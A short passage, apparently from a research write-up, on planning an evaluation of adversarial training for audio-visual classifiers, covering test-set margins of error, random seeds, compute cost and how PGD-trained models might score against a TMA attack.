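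The test set has to be large enough to show differences of a few points. An accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points on Tian and Xu's 3,103 test clips from Kinetics-Sounds, and almost 10 points on their 104 clips from MIT-MUSIC. Training each model from three random seeds would show how much of a difference is due to chance. Six kinds of adversarial training, two fusion layers and three seeds make 36 runs. At 11 times the usual computation each, they would take as much computation as about 400 ordinary runs.

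The PGD row would be the most informative. If a PGD-trained model scored 45% under PGD and 44% under TMA, the new search objective would make the attack barely stronger. If it scored 45% and 25%, PGD would be missing many harmful perturbations within the budgets, and a comparison with the TMA row would show whether training on TMA fixes that weakness or only replaces it with another. A better search within the same budgets wouldn't fix a low score in the delay column, because PGD training never covered delays.
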